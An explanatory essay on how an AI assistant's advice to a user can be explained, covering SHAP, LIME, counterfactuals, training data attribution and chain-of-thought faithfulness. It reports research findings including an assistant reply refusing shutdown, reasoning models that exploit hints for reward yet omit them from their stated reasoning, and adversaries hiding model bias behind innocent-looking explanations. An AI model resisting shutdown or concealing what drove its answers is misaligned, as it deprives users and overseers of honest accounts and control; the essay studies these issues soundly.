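The same calculation gives 16 for age and −6 for the mortgage. The three scores add up to 30, the difference between 40% with none of the facts and 70% with all of them.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores must add up to the output (*local accuracy*), which the LIME fit above failed to do. Absent features must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score must not fall. But these properties don't guarantee that a score answers Maria's question. The note's score is 20, yet deleting it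 from her full record lowers the probability by only 10 points, from 70% to 60%.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people understand automated decisions, contest them and get different ones in future. A computer searches for the altered input x′ that is closest to the real input x and gives the opposite answer:

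minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 50%

Suppose that in Maria's case the search may only delete facts, and d is the number of deletions. Deleting the note leaves "yes" at 60%, deleting her age leaves it at 64%, and deleting the mortgage raises it to 76%. No single deletion reverses the answer. Deleting both her age and the note lowers "yes" to 34%, so the explanation would be "If your record had mentioned neither your age nor early retirement, the answer would probably have been no."

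This is easier to understand than a list of scores, but it depends on how the software measures distance. If the search can also change values, someone has to decide whether adding a third to Maria's mortgage is a bigger change than deleting two notes. A chatbot can also write a sentence like this even if no one has run the search.

### The cost for all 40 facts

Three facts have eight combinations, but 40 have 2⁴⁰, or 1,099,511,627,776. At one query a second, trying them all would take about 35,000 years.

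In practice, software estimates SHAP scores from a sample of orders. In the three-fact example, the note adds 30 points in half of the orders and 10 in the other half, so an average over 100 random orders would typically fall within about a point of the true score. If the points each fact adds varied about as much in Maria's full record, 100 orders would give similar accuracy and take roughly 3,900 queries. A researcher could run that many, but Maria wouldn't do it by hand.

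Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* usually needs fewer queries. It fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but gives each set of facts the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, the fitted scores are the Shapley values. With 40 facts, a set that lacks only one has a weight of 0.025, while a set that lacks 20 has a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹³. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also surveys faster methods for particular types of model.

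Scores change between runs because of the sampling, even if the model and input stay the same. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation for a model that predicts income from census data. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across runs than Kernel SHAP, although the two methods used different amounts of computation.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

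Most of the altered inputs don't describe any real person. For example, software might delete the fact that Maria is married but keep her husband's heart condition. How a model responds to such a record may reveal little about how it responds to real ones.

With tables of data, software usually removes a value by replacing it with other people's values. It can draw these from everyone, which might produce a 23-year-old with 30 years' service. It can also draw them only from people whose other details match Maria's. That avoids impossible combinations, but if length of service helps to predict age, it can receive credit for the answer even if the model ignores it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent.

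The problem is milder for a language model, because a record with one note missing isn't in itself a strange input. Developers can also train a model to handle missing input, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Adversaries can exploit the weakness in ordinary models. Patel cites earlier work in which an adversary used a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide the model's bias behind innocent-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

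### Facts that overlap

The scores for Maria's age and the note depend on how SHAP divides an effect they share. Together they account for 36 points in the example, whether or not the mortgage is present. SHAP splits this into 16 and 20 by averaging over the orders in which the facts can be added. Deleting either one alone has a much smaller effect, because the other still suggests retirement.

The split can hide large differences between models. Another adviser might give "yes" a probability of 40% with none of the three facts, 76% with age alone, 80% with the note alone and 76% with both. The mortgage would lower each figure by six points. This adviser's SHAP scores are also 20 for the note, 16 for age and −6 for the mortgage, and it also gives Maria a 70% "yes", but deleting the note from her full record leaves that probability unchanged.

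One remedy is to score overlapping facts as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed. For Maria, a joint score of 36 for "signs of approaching retirement" would be clearer than separate scores for each sign. Someone would still have to find the groups among her 40 facts.

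### The choice of baseline

Every score compares the model's output for the real input with a baseline. *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes two common baselines: the model's average output and its output for a neutral input such as an empty string.

The baseline can change the sign of a score. With Maria's other facts in place, adding her age raises the probability of "yes" from 64% to 70%, so being 58 counts in favour of accepting. But if she is compared with an otherwise identical woman of 64, for whom the model gives 78%, being 58 counts against accepting by eight points. Both statements are true, and an explanation that shows only "your age: +6" leaves out the baseline.

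The way a fact is recorded can also change the explanation without changing the prediction. Maria's record might give her age as "58" or as "late fifties". Patel trained an income model and then, without changing the model, replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. In one version with three bands, the oldest ran from 44 to 90, so the model would have treated a 58-year-old as 67. Depending on the bands, the predicted income class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people tested, while for 45% to 94% the class stayed the same but the SHAP score for age changed by more than repeat runs would normally produce.

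These changes were partly legitimate, since the model received different ages. The ranking of features also barely changed. Patel's result therefore gives more reason to distrust the exact size of a score than the list of important facts.

### Disagreement between methods

From the same eight probabilities, SHAP gives the note 20 points, LIME gives it 16.7 and simple deletion gives it 10. All three figures are correct. They differ because each method measures something slightly different.

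On real data, methods also often disagree about the order of importance. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such conflicts. They then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset had seven facts about each criminal defendant. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those facts in opposite directions for some defendants. In 86% of their responses, practitioners shown conflicting explanations either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

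In the same study, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on which regions of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. Agreement was much worse on news text than on tables of data, and the study suggests that it declines as models become more complex and features more numerous. If so, agreement should be low for a language model reading 40 notes, because the model is very complex and the notes contain many features.

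*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a more recent paper on credit risk, found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. Partial agreement like this would justify telling Maria that a fact was among the important ones, but not that it was the most important.

A fluent summary doesn't settle such conflicts. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can reliably restate a SHAP ranking they receive, but a faithful restatement repeats any fault in the ranking.

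### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some feature attribution scores can be useless for certain questions. Their theorem covers methods, such as SHAP, that are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. A linear method treats each feature separately if the model only adds up separate effects.

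The theorem is about how the output responds when one feature changes near its real value, such as whether a slightly larger pension would make "yes" more or less likely. Any test that uses only the scores satisfies:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance that it gives no false alarm for a model without it. Both are calculated for the worst case among the possible models. A coin toss achieves a half on each, so scores of a half guarantee nothing better than guessing.

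Suppose a model's only input is the size of Maria's pension. The model gives her 70%, and its average over the comparison group is 40%. Completeness requires the pension's score to equal the difference, 30 points. The score is the same whether a slightly larger pension would raise or lower the output, so we can't tell the direction from the score.

The theorem has two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its real value, and the baseline includes values outside the range being tested.
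- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the real value and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

The theorem limits the conclusions that people can draw from the scores. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which is not complete, or a note that is either present or absent. The example of the adviser whose answer doesn't change when the note is deleted shows that SHAP scores can mislead in the second case too.

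A worst case might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to predict how outputs would respond to changes in single features. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

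### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Different models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features. Researchers call this the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If older employees in a dataset tend to have longer service, one model might rely on age and another on length of service, and both could advise Maria to accept. Telling her that her age decided the advice would then be correct only for the first model.

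Maria's answer can still be explained, because a particular model produced it. But an accurate explanation of that model isn't evidence that age is what matters in severance decisions. The reasons behind her advice could also change after a software update even if the advice stays the same. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should reveal such differences between models, and should match only if the models work the same way internally.

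It is less clear how often this problem arises. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) compared 16 models of house prices that performed about equally well, and 27 such models of wine quality. The top features differed in only 10% to 12% of comparisons between models when SHAP was used, and in 3% or fewer with LIME. In most of the conflicting cases, changing the features didn't show a matching difference in the models' behavior, so the conflict often came from the explanation method. However, the datasets had only 8 and 11 features, and all the house-price models belonged to one family.

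*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proposes collecting a set of explanations instead of choosing one. Li generated credit scores from a known formula and trained five types of model on them. SHAP's values differed between the models, but only the two least important features changed places in the ranking, so the conflict was fairly mild. In Li's system, one language model writes explanations, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions based on the prediction errors. The system hides a random 20% of the features in each round to encourage varied explanations, then combines the results.

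The approach may be useful for prediction, but it addresses a different question from Maria's. Here, an explanation is *faithful* if it correctly predicts how a model's output changes when the cited factors change, whereas Li uses the word to mean closeness to the true relationships in the data. Li's proof that a suitable set of explanations exists also assumes that a badly wrong explanation can't lead to near-optimal predictions. The Rashomon effect gives some reason to doubt this, since a model can predict well while relying on the wrong features.

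### Testing one fact directly

These problems mostly come from summarising a model's behaviour in one score per fact. Maria may only want to know whether the mistaken note changed her advice. Asking the model the same question with and without the note, and changing nothing else, answers that directly.

If the provider reveals token probabilities, two queries, one with the note and one without, are enough to show the probability of "yes" falling from 70% to 60%. If Maria sees only the replies, she needs many more queries because each reply is partly random. She would need about 350 runs with the note and 350 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate.

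Bilodeau and colleagues prove that direct testing can succeed where SHAP fails, provided the output can't change too abruptly. In their example, a tester wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations detect this over 90% of the time with no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% detection rate after five evaluations. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features, so the method works best for questions about only a few.

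Even a sound test can make facts seem less important than they are if it deletes them one at a time. Deleting the note lowers "yes" by 10 points and deleting Maria's age lowers it by 6, but deleting both reverses the answer. Testing every pair of her 40 facts would take another 780 comparisons. The tester also has to check that the assistant can't find the note's information elsewhere, such as in an old chat.

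### What a correct attribution leaves out

Even with exact scores for all 40 facts and a sensible baseline, Maria would learn only how her facts moved the probability away from that baseline. In the three-fact example, the scores account for the 30 percentage points between 40% and 70%. The first 40 points come from her question, the other 37 facts and what the model learned in training.

The scores also don't show why a fact pushed the answer one way or the other. Two advisers could produce the same eight probabilities for different reasons. One has learned that employers who offer packages often dismiss older staff soon afterwards, so a job at 58 is unlikely to last. The other has learned that people of 58 who ask about severance usually want to retire. LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual search use only the eight probabilities, so they give the same explanation for both advisers. But Maria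 doesn't want to retire, so only the first adviser's reason could be a good one for her to accept the package.

A further test might distinguish the two advisers. If Maria added "I intend to work until 65" to her question, her age should have much less effect on the advice from the one that assumed she wanted to retire. But someone would have to think of that belief before testing for it, because nobody has a list of the general beliefs in the model's weights, as they do of the 40 facts in her record. Even if the test identified the belief, Maria still wouldn't know whether the model had learned it from employment statistics or from a few hundred forum posts.

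## Tracing a recommendation to the training data

*Training data attribution* estimates which training examples contributed to an output, and by how much. In principle, Maria could use it to find out whether her assistant's claims about jobs at 58 came from employment statistics or from forum posts. Data reach her answer by four routes, and attribution covers the ones that change the model's weights. She doesn't need it for her stored notes, because she can delete a note, ask again, and see whether the answer changes.

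### The counterfactual question

Suppose the corpus contains a post by a man who accepted a package at 57 and was glad he did. The post's influence on Maria's answer is the amount by which the answer's log-probability would change if the developer left the post out and retrained the model from the start. Researchers also ask how the log-probability would change if the corpus contained an extra copy of the post. For small effects, the two changes are about equal in size and opposite in sign.

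Whoever traces the recommendation has to choose which output to measure. The log-probability of the whole reply Maria received depends on everything in it, including the grammar and the polite opening, so many influential examples would have nothing to do with the verdict. The log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" comes closer to what she wants to know.

An exact answer would take one training run for each example, or three billion runs for a corpus of three billion documents. Training is also partly random, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the difference can hide the effect of a single post. *Influence functions* avoid retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

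### The influence function

An influence function starts from the finished model and estimates how its weights would shift if one example counted slightly more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the influence of a training example z on an output f as:

I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

- θ* stands for the model's final weights, and L(z, θ*) is its error on the example. The gradient ∇L lists how fast that error rises as each weight increases. The minus sign reverses the direction, so that the weights move towards making the example more probable.
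- H, the *Hessian*, is the table of second derivatives of the average error over the whole corpus. Its inverse keeps the shift small in directions that would quickly worsen the model's predictions of other text.
- ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight.

In a corpus of N examples, one extra copy changes the output by about I(z)/N.

A model with a single weight illustrates the formula. The weight estimates how many months people spend looking for a job after taking a package. The model was trained on 100 accounts with an average of 10 months, and its error on each account is half the squared difference between the weight and the length of the search. For an added account of a 30-month search, the gradient is 10 − 30 = −20. H is 1, and ∇f is also 1 because the output is the weight itself. The influence is therefore 20, and the predicted change from adding the account is 20/100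 = 0.2 months. Recalculating the average gives 1,030/101 = 10.198, a change of 0.198.

### Why large models need approximations

For a model with 52 billion weights, H has 52 billion rows and as many columns, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. No computer can store that table, let alone invert it. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the table from two much smaller ones. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, so its part of H has 10¹⁶ entries, while the two smaller tables have 100 million each.

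The gradients also take a lot of computation, because the software has to run the model forwards and backwards on every training sequence it scores. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that ranking a whole corpus for one question would take about as much computation as the original training. Researchers therefore score a sample and process many questions together.

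Even unlimited computing power would leave a further problem. The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, but developers stop earlier, and many different sets can fit the data equally well. H may then have no usable inverse. The standard remedy is to add a small constant to H's diagonal, but this changes what the score measures. The score now estimates how the model would change if someone adjusted it to fit the example better while keeping its weights and other outputs close to their present values. In tests on models of up to 810 million weights, Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC estimates this quantity about as well as a far slower method. They left open how well the quantity represents what happens in training.

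### How widely influence is spread

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. They searched millions of training sequences for the ones that had made particular short texts, including replies from an AI assistant, more probable.

In one reply, the assistant refused to be shut down and said that it enjoyed living and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and one of them was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. For larger models, the most influential text generally had a theme related to the output, even if it shared few words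 with it.

In the model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all the positive influence, depending on the text. But the scan covered several million sequences, so 1% is still tens of thousands.

No single training sequence had much influence on an output. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole output by 1, making the output about 2.7 times as probable. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight texts that Grosse and colleagues plotted. They concluded that the model had learned these outputs from many examples together.

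A rough calculation shows how many training sequences might contribute to a single phrase. A model that had learned nothing would give each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 a natural log-probability of −11.5, so a three-token phrase would score −34.5. If the trained model gives the phrase −4.5, training has added 30 *nats*, the units of natural log-probability. If no sequence contributes more than 0.1 nats, at least 30/0.1 = 300 sequences must have contributed. A list of the top ten would account for at most 1 nat of the 30, or about 3%.

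This calculation assumes that the effects of separate sequences add up, which they often don't. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the summed scores of documents do not equal the effect of the group. The scores also describe the effect of showing one more copy of a sequence to a finished model. The first post about severance the model processed probably taught it more than another would now, so fewer than 300 sequences might be enough. But some sequences make the phrase less probable, and others have to offset them, which raises the number. The figure of 300 is therefore only a guide to scale. It also covers just three tokens, and Maria's reply is far longer.

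Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus, so they may have missed more influential sequences. They also studied models before any training on human preferences. Their results help explain how the model became able to write a reply. They don't explain why the finished assistant gave that reply rather than another, and for Maria the choice between "yes" and "no" is what matters.

### Facts and reasoning

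Ruis and colleagues asked whether models use their training data differently when they recall a fact and when they work something out. They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and scored 5 million training documents containing about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical questions that required simple reasoning.

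For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared in those documents, even when it was elsewhere in the sample.

The documents that influenced answers to reasoning questions tended to show a method. Many, for example, explained how to calculate the slope of a line, using a formula or code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers, while the influential documents for factual questions mostly differed from question to question. Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

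As a partial check on their scores, Ruis and colleagues removed the highest-scoring documents from the data used to fine-tune a model and trained it again. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports the scores for fine-tuning, which uses far less data than the original training.

Advice about severance combines both kinds of question. The rule for taxing a lump sum is a fact, and a trace might find a page that states it. Weighing a year's pay against an uncertain job is more like reasoning, so the influential documents might be worked examples of other financial decisions that don't mention severance. This is a guess, because arithmetic is very different from career advice. The sample was also small by current standards. DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens are about 13,000 times as many.

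### Later tests of accuracy

Researchers have begun to test influence scores against models they train themselves. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on as many as 5.6 billion tokens. They then removed all the sentences they could find that expressed a particular fact or grammatical pattern and retrained the models. If a model lost the knowledge, they had good reason to think the knowledge came from the removed sentences, and they could check whether the influence scores pointed to those sentences.

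On average, the removed sentences generally scored higher than the rest, but the lists of top sources were less reliable. One grammatical pattern appeared in up to 86% of its ten highest-ranked sentences, but another appeared in only 30%. For facts, the share of top sentences containing them was at most 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. With the method that was most consistent overall, 66% of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts named only one of the two things the fact connects, and only 19% named both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a sentence naming only one might mention Paris but not France.

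The retraining also showed that removing the apparent sources of a fact from the training data doesn't always remove the fact from the model. The Wikipedia model could correctly produce about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus covered well. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that connected the two halves of each of these facts, along with many that mentioned just one half. The retrained model lost 261 of the facts and kept the other 400 or so. Those may have survived because the filter missed some sentences or because the model guessed the right answers from related facts.

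Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reversed the usual calculation. They adjusted a model to make a generated text more probable, adjusted another copy to make it less probable, and looked for the training examples on which the two copies differed most. They then compared methods by training the original model for one further step on each method's top examples and measuring how much the probability of the text changed:

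| Method of choosing ten examples | Average change, Wikipedia text | Average change, literary text |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9% | 50% |
| Keyword search | 57% | 103% |
| TrackStar, an influence method | 9% | 56% |
| The reversed calculation | 78% | 355% |

The comparison may be unfair to TrackStar, which ran without one of its usual corrections. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained their literary model without the training examples that each method ranked highest for four generated passages. Removing the examples chosen by their own method made the most difference, but they had trained the model on only 2 million tokens.

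Progress in accuracy therefore comes mostly from work on models thousands of times smaller than the ones people ask for advice. It isn't obvious which way the results would change with size. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the gap between the passages that influence an answer and those that state the fact narrows with scale. But according to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies of large language models find that influence scores can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing data or changing its weight.

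Recommendations are hard to trace partly because a whole document is too coarse a unit. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model that sometimes wrote toxic text. Removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. The document scores had lumped together common function words, odd tokens in harmless text and toxic passages. When Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens instead and discouraged the model from learning the worst clusters, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. A useful trace of Maria's advice might likewise have to identify sentences within documents.

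### Influence, similarity and matching text

Reports about the "sources" of an AI answer often treat three relations as the same. The examples below apply them to Maria's case.

| Relation | What a search looks for | A training document that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text | The same words as in the answer | A leaflet that contains one of the assistant's phrases |
| Similarity | The same subject or meaning | A post about a package at 57, in quite different words |
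| Causal influence | A change in the answer's probability if the document were missing | Any document with that effect, whatever it is about |

Matching text is by far the easiest to find. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens of an open model in about 4.5 seconds per answer. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the system can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The system keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and sorts the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the question and answer.

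Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as causes of the output or evidence for it. A stock phrase about severance may appear on thousands of pages that had no particular effect on Maria's "yes". Exact matching also misses sources that say the same thing differently. In a test on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables alone stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, except in very short fragments.

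Similarity searches handle paraphrase better. The software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for passages with similar numbers. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the complete training corpora of two families of small models, which took about 20 terabytes of index files. Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be interpretable, also retrieves similar training data.

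A training passage can resemble a model's answer but lack the fact that matters. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this in *DataDignity* by adding 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles to the training of nine open models. They also wrote decoys that kept an article's subject and style but removed or changed the facts needed to answer a question. The best existing search method placed a true source among its top ten results 37.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for a ranking model trained to reject the decoys. The test doesn't address influence, which Li and colleagues treat as a separate, causal question.

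A training passage's similarity to an answer is an unreliable sign of its influence on that answer. The desert scene had nothing to do with AI, but it helped produce the assistant's refusal to be shut down. Grosse and colleagues also found that a training sequence had almost no influence if the key phrases came in the reverse order. A sentence could therefore state the same fact as the answer and have had hardly any effect on it.

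Similarity is still a reasonable clue to influence. Keyword search doesn't use a model's weights, yet it easily beat TrackStar in the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues. Maria could use a list of similar documents to decide where to look for causes, but she would then need an influence estimate or a retraining test to find out whether any of those documents affected the recommendation.

### Corpora that outsiders can't see

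OLMoTrace works because the developer of its models publishes all the training data, unlike the makers of the leading assistants. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how well outsiders can trace a model's outputs to its training data with incomplete access to the model. If they know its general design, they can train a substitute on the same data and obtain useful attribution scores, even if the substitute is a different size. A substitute of a different design did not produce useful scores, even when the researchers could send queries to the original.

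All of these experiments assume that the outsider has the training data. Zhang and colleagues consider not having the data a more serious obstacle than not having access to the model, because without the data there would be nothing to rank. Outsiders could still try to test whether a particular document was in the corpus. Maria might check one of her own old posts that way, but she couldn't discover a post she had never seen.

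Disclosure laws only partly help trace a recommendation to its training data. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues cited the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. Such a summary might show that the corpus included employment forums, but no one could use it to calculate how much a particular post influenced a recommendation.

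The developer has the data and the weights, so it could trace answers itself. But given the computation that Ruis and colleagues describe, it could not search the full corpus for every user's question. Maria would also have to trust the developer's choice of method, because different methods can point to different sources. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that gives the result they want. For instance, a developer accused of training on pirated books would prefer a method that ranked those books low.

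Publishing detailed traces could help attackers. Matlin and colleagues note that a map from training data to a model's abilities could show them which documents to plant.

### Other people's records

Even a developer willing to show Maria the sources might have good reasons not to. The most relevant documents for her could be accounts by people who lost their jobs in their fifties, with details of their debts, illnesses and marriages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could make personal information in the training data easier to find. The people who wrote these accounts may have posted them in public, but a post buried in an old forum is less exposed than one an assistant shows to everyone who asks about severance.

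Removing names would not always protect people's privacy. A post by a 57-year-old engineer laid off from the only factory in a small town may identify him even without his name. If the developer also removed his age, job and town, Maria could no longer tell whether his situation was like hers. If 300 sequences shaped the answer, a complete list might expose 300 people.

Likewise, if the developer trains on Maria's conversations, her husband's heart condition could turn up in the trace of somebody else's answer. The developer could publish only totals, such as the share of influence that came from forums, but then nobody outside the company could check the individual scores behind them.

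### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Even without these obstacles, a complete and accurate list of every document that influenced her answer would show Maria where the assistant's beliefs came from, but not whether they were true. Matlin and colleagues separate *contributive* attribution, which identifies the data that shaped an output, from *corroborative* attribution, which identifies sources that support it. A document can do either without the other. The Hal scene contributed to an assistant's claim that it enjoyed living, but a novel is not evidence that the claim is true. A government table published after training ended could support a claim about employment without having contributed to it.

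The documents' origins can still give Maria reason to doubt the claim. If all 300 copied a single article, she would have one source rather than 300. If most were leaflets by companies that wanted staff to leave, she would have reason to look for an opinion from someone with less at stake. Either way, she would still need other evidence to find out whether the claim was correct.

Suppose the list showed that the assistant had learned from a few hundred forum posts that 58-year-olds who refuse a package usually lose their jobs soon after. People who refused and kept their jobs have less reason to write about it, so the posts probably exaggerate the risk. To find out by how much, someone would have to follow employees who refused a package and count how many still had their jobs two or three years later.

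## The model's own account of its reasons

Maria can get an explanation without a researcher, because the assistant wrote several paragraphs of reasons under its "yes" and she can ask it for more. These reasons are in plain language, take almost no effort to produce, and are probably the only explanation most users ever read.

A model can give its reasons in a *chain of thought*, the intermediate text it writes before its answer, or in a *rationale*, an account it writes afterward. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, which an assistant may hide or show only in summary.

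The order matters because a model produces each token from the text before it. A chain of thought can therefore affect the answer that follows it, but a rationale comes too late to do so. Suppose Maria's assistant writes no chain of thought and begins its reply with "yes" 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, it begins with "no" and gives reasons for refusing the package. Both sets of reasons might read well, but the random choice of one token alone determined which set she received.

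A rationale can still be accurate. The model has the same weights and the same 40 facts in its context when it writes the rationale, so it may well name the facts that mattered. But a chain of thought can be irrelevant if the model would have given the same answer without it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models by cutting chains short or adding mistakes to them, and found that how much the answers depended on the chains varied substantially from task to task.

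### Why training for good answers is not enough

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that models learn common patterns of argument from human writing, such as using "because" to introduce an explanation. A model that continues such a pattern will produce a plausible reason for taking a severance package, but that reason may not be what raised its probability of answering "yes". Using Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, where explanations are proposed, and the context of justification, where they are tested, Floridi and colleagues argue that language models do only the former.

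Training on human preferences doesn't correct inaccurate rationales. Raters can judge whether a rationale is *plausible* (convincing to them), but they can't see the computation that produced the answer. A convincing but inaccurate rationale can therefore score as high as an accurate one.

Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Two chains of thought that end in the same answer earn the same reward, even if only one mentions a hint that decided the answer. This training can make chains more useful, because a model needs to write down intermediate results during a long calculation, but it doesn't reward the model for disclosing everything that influenced it. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose results Young reports, found that models that had learned through such training to exploit hints for reward mentioned those hints in fewer than 2% of cases.

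A model's explanations of its own advice could be accurate even though it learned the habit of giving them from human writing, so researchers have to test them.

### Planting a factor and looking for it in the account

The standard test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer the hint suggested.
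4. Check whether the model's account acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. If adding the early-retirement note changed Maria's answer from "no" to "yes" and the reasons given were only about the job market, the account would have left out a deciding factor.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model's chain of thought mentions what changed its answer. They added biasing features to reasoning questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in the positions of the correct options. These features shifted the models' answers on several tasks, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. Chen and colleagues later used six kinds of hint with multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%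 of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length isn't evidence that an explanation is complete.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and similar hints. The five hints that added text to the question changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs that included them. According to a language model used as a judge, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was almost no help in predicting its rate.

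The result also depended heavily on the type of hint and the method of scoring:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
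| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The search counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and only unclear cases went to the panel. The judge looked for signs that the reasoning relied on the hint. If the model mentioned the professor and then claimed to reach the same answer independently, its chain of thought would pass the search but could fail with the judge. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate.

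The hint about an earlier conversation is closest to Maria's situation, because her assistant's memory also brings old conversations into new ones. According to the judge, models were least likely to acknowledge this hint.

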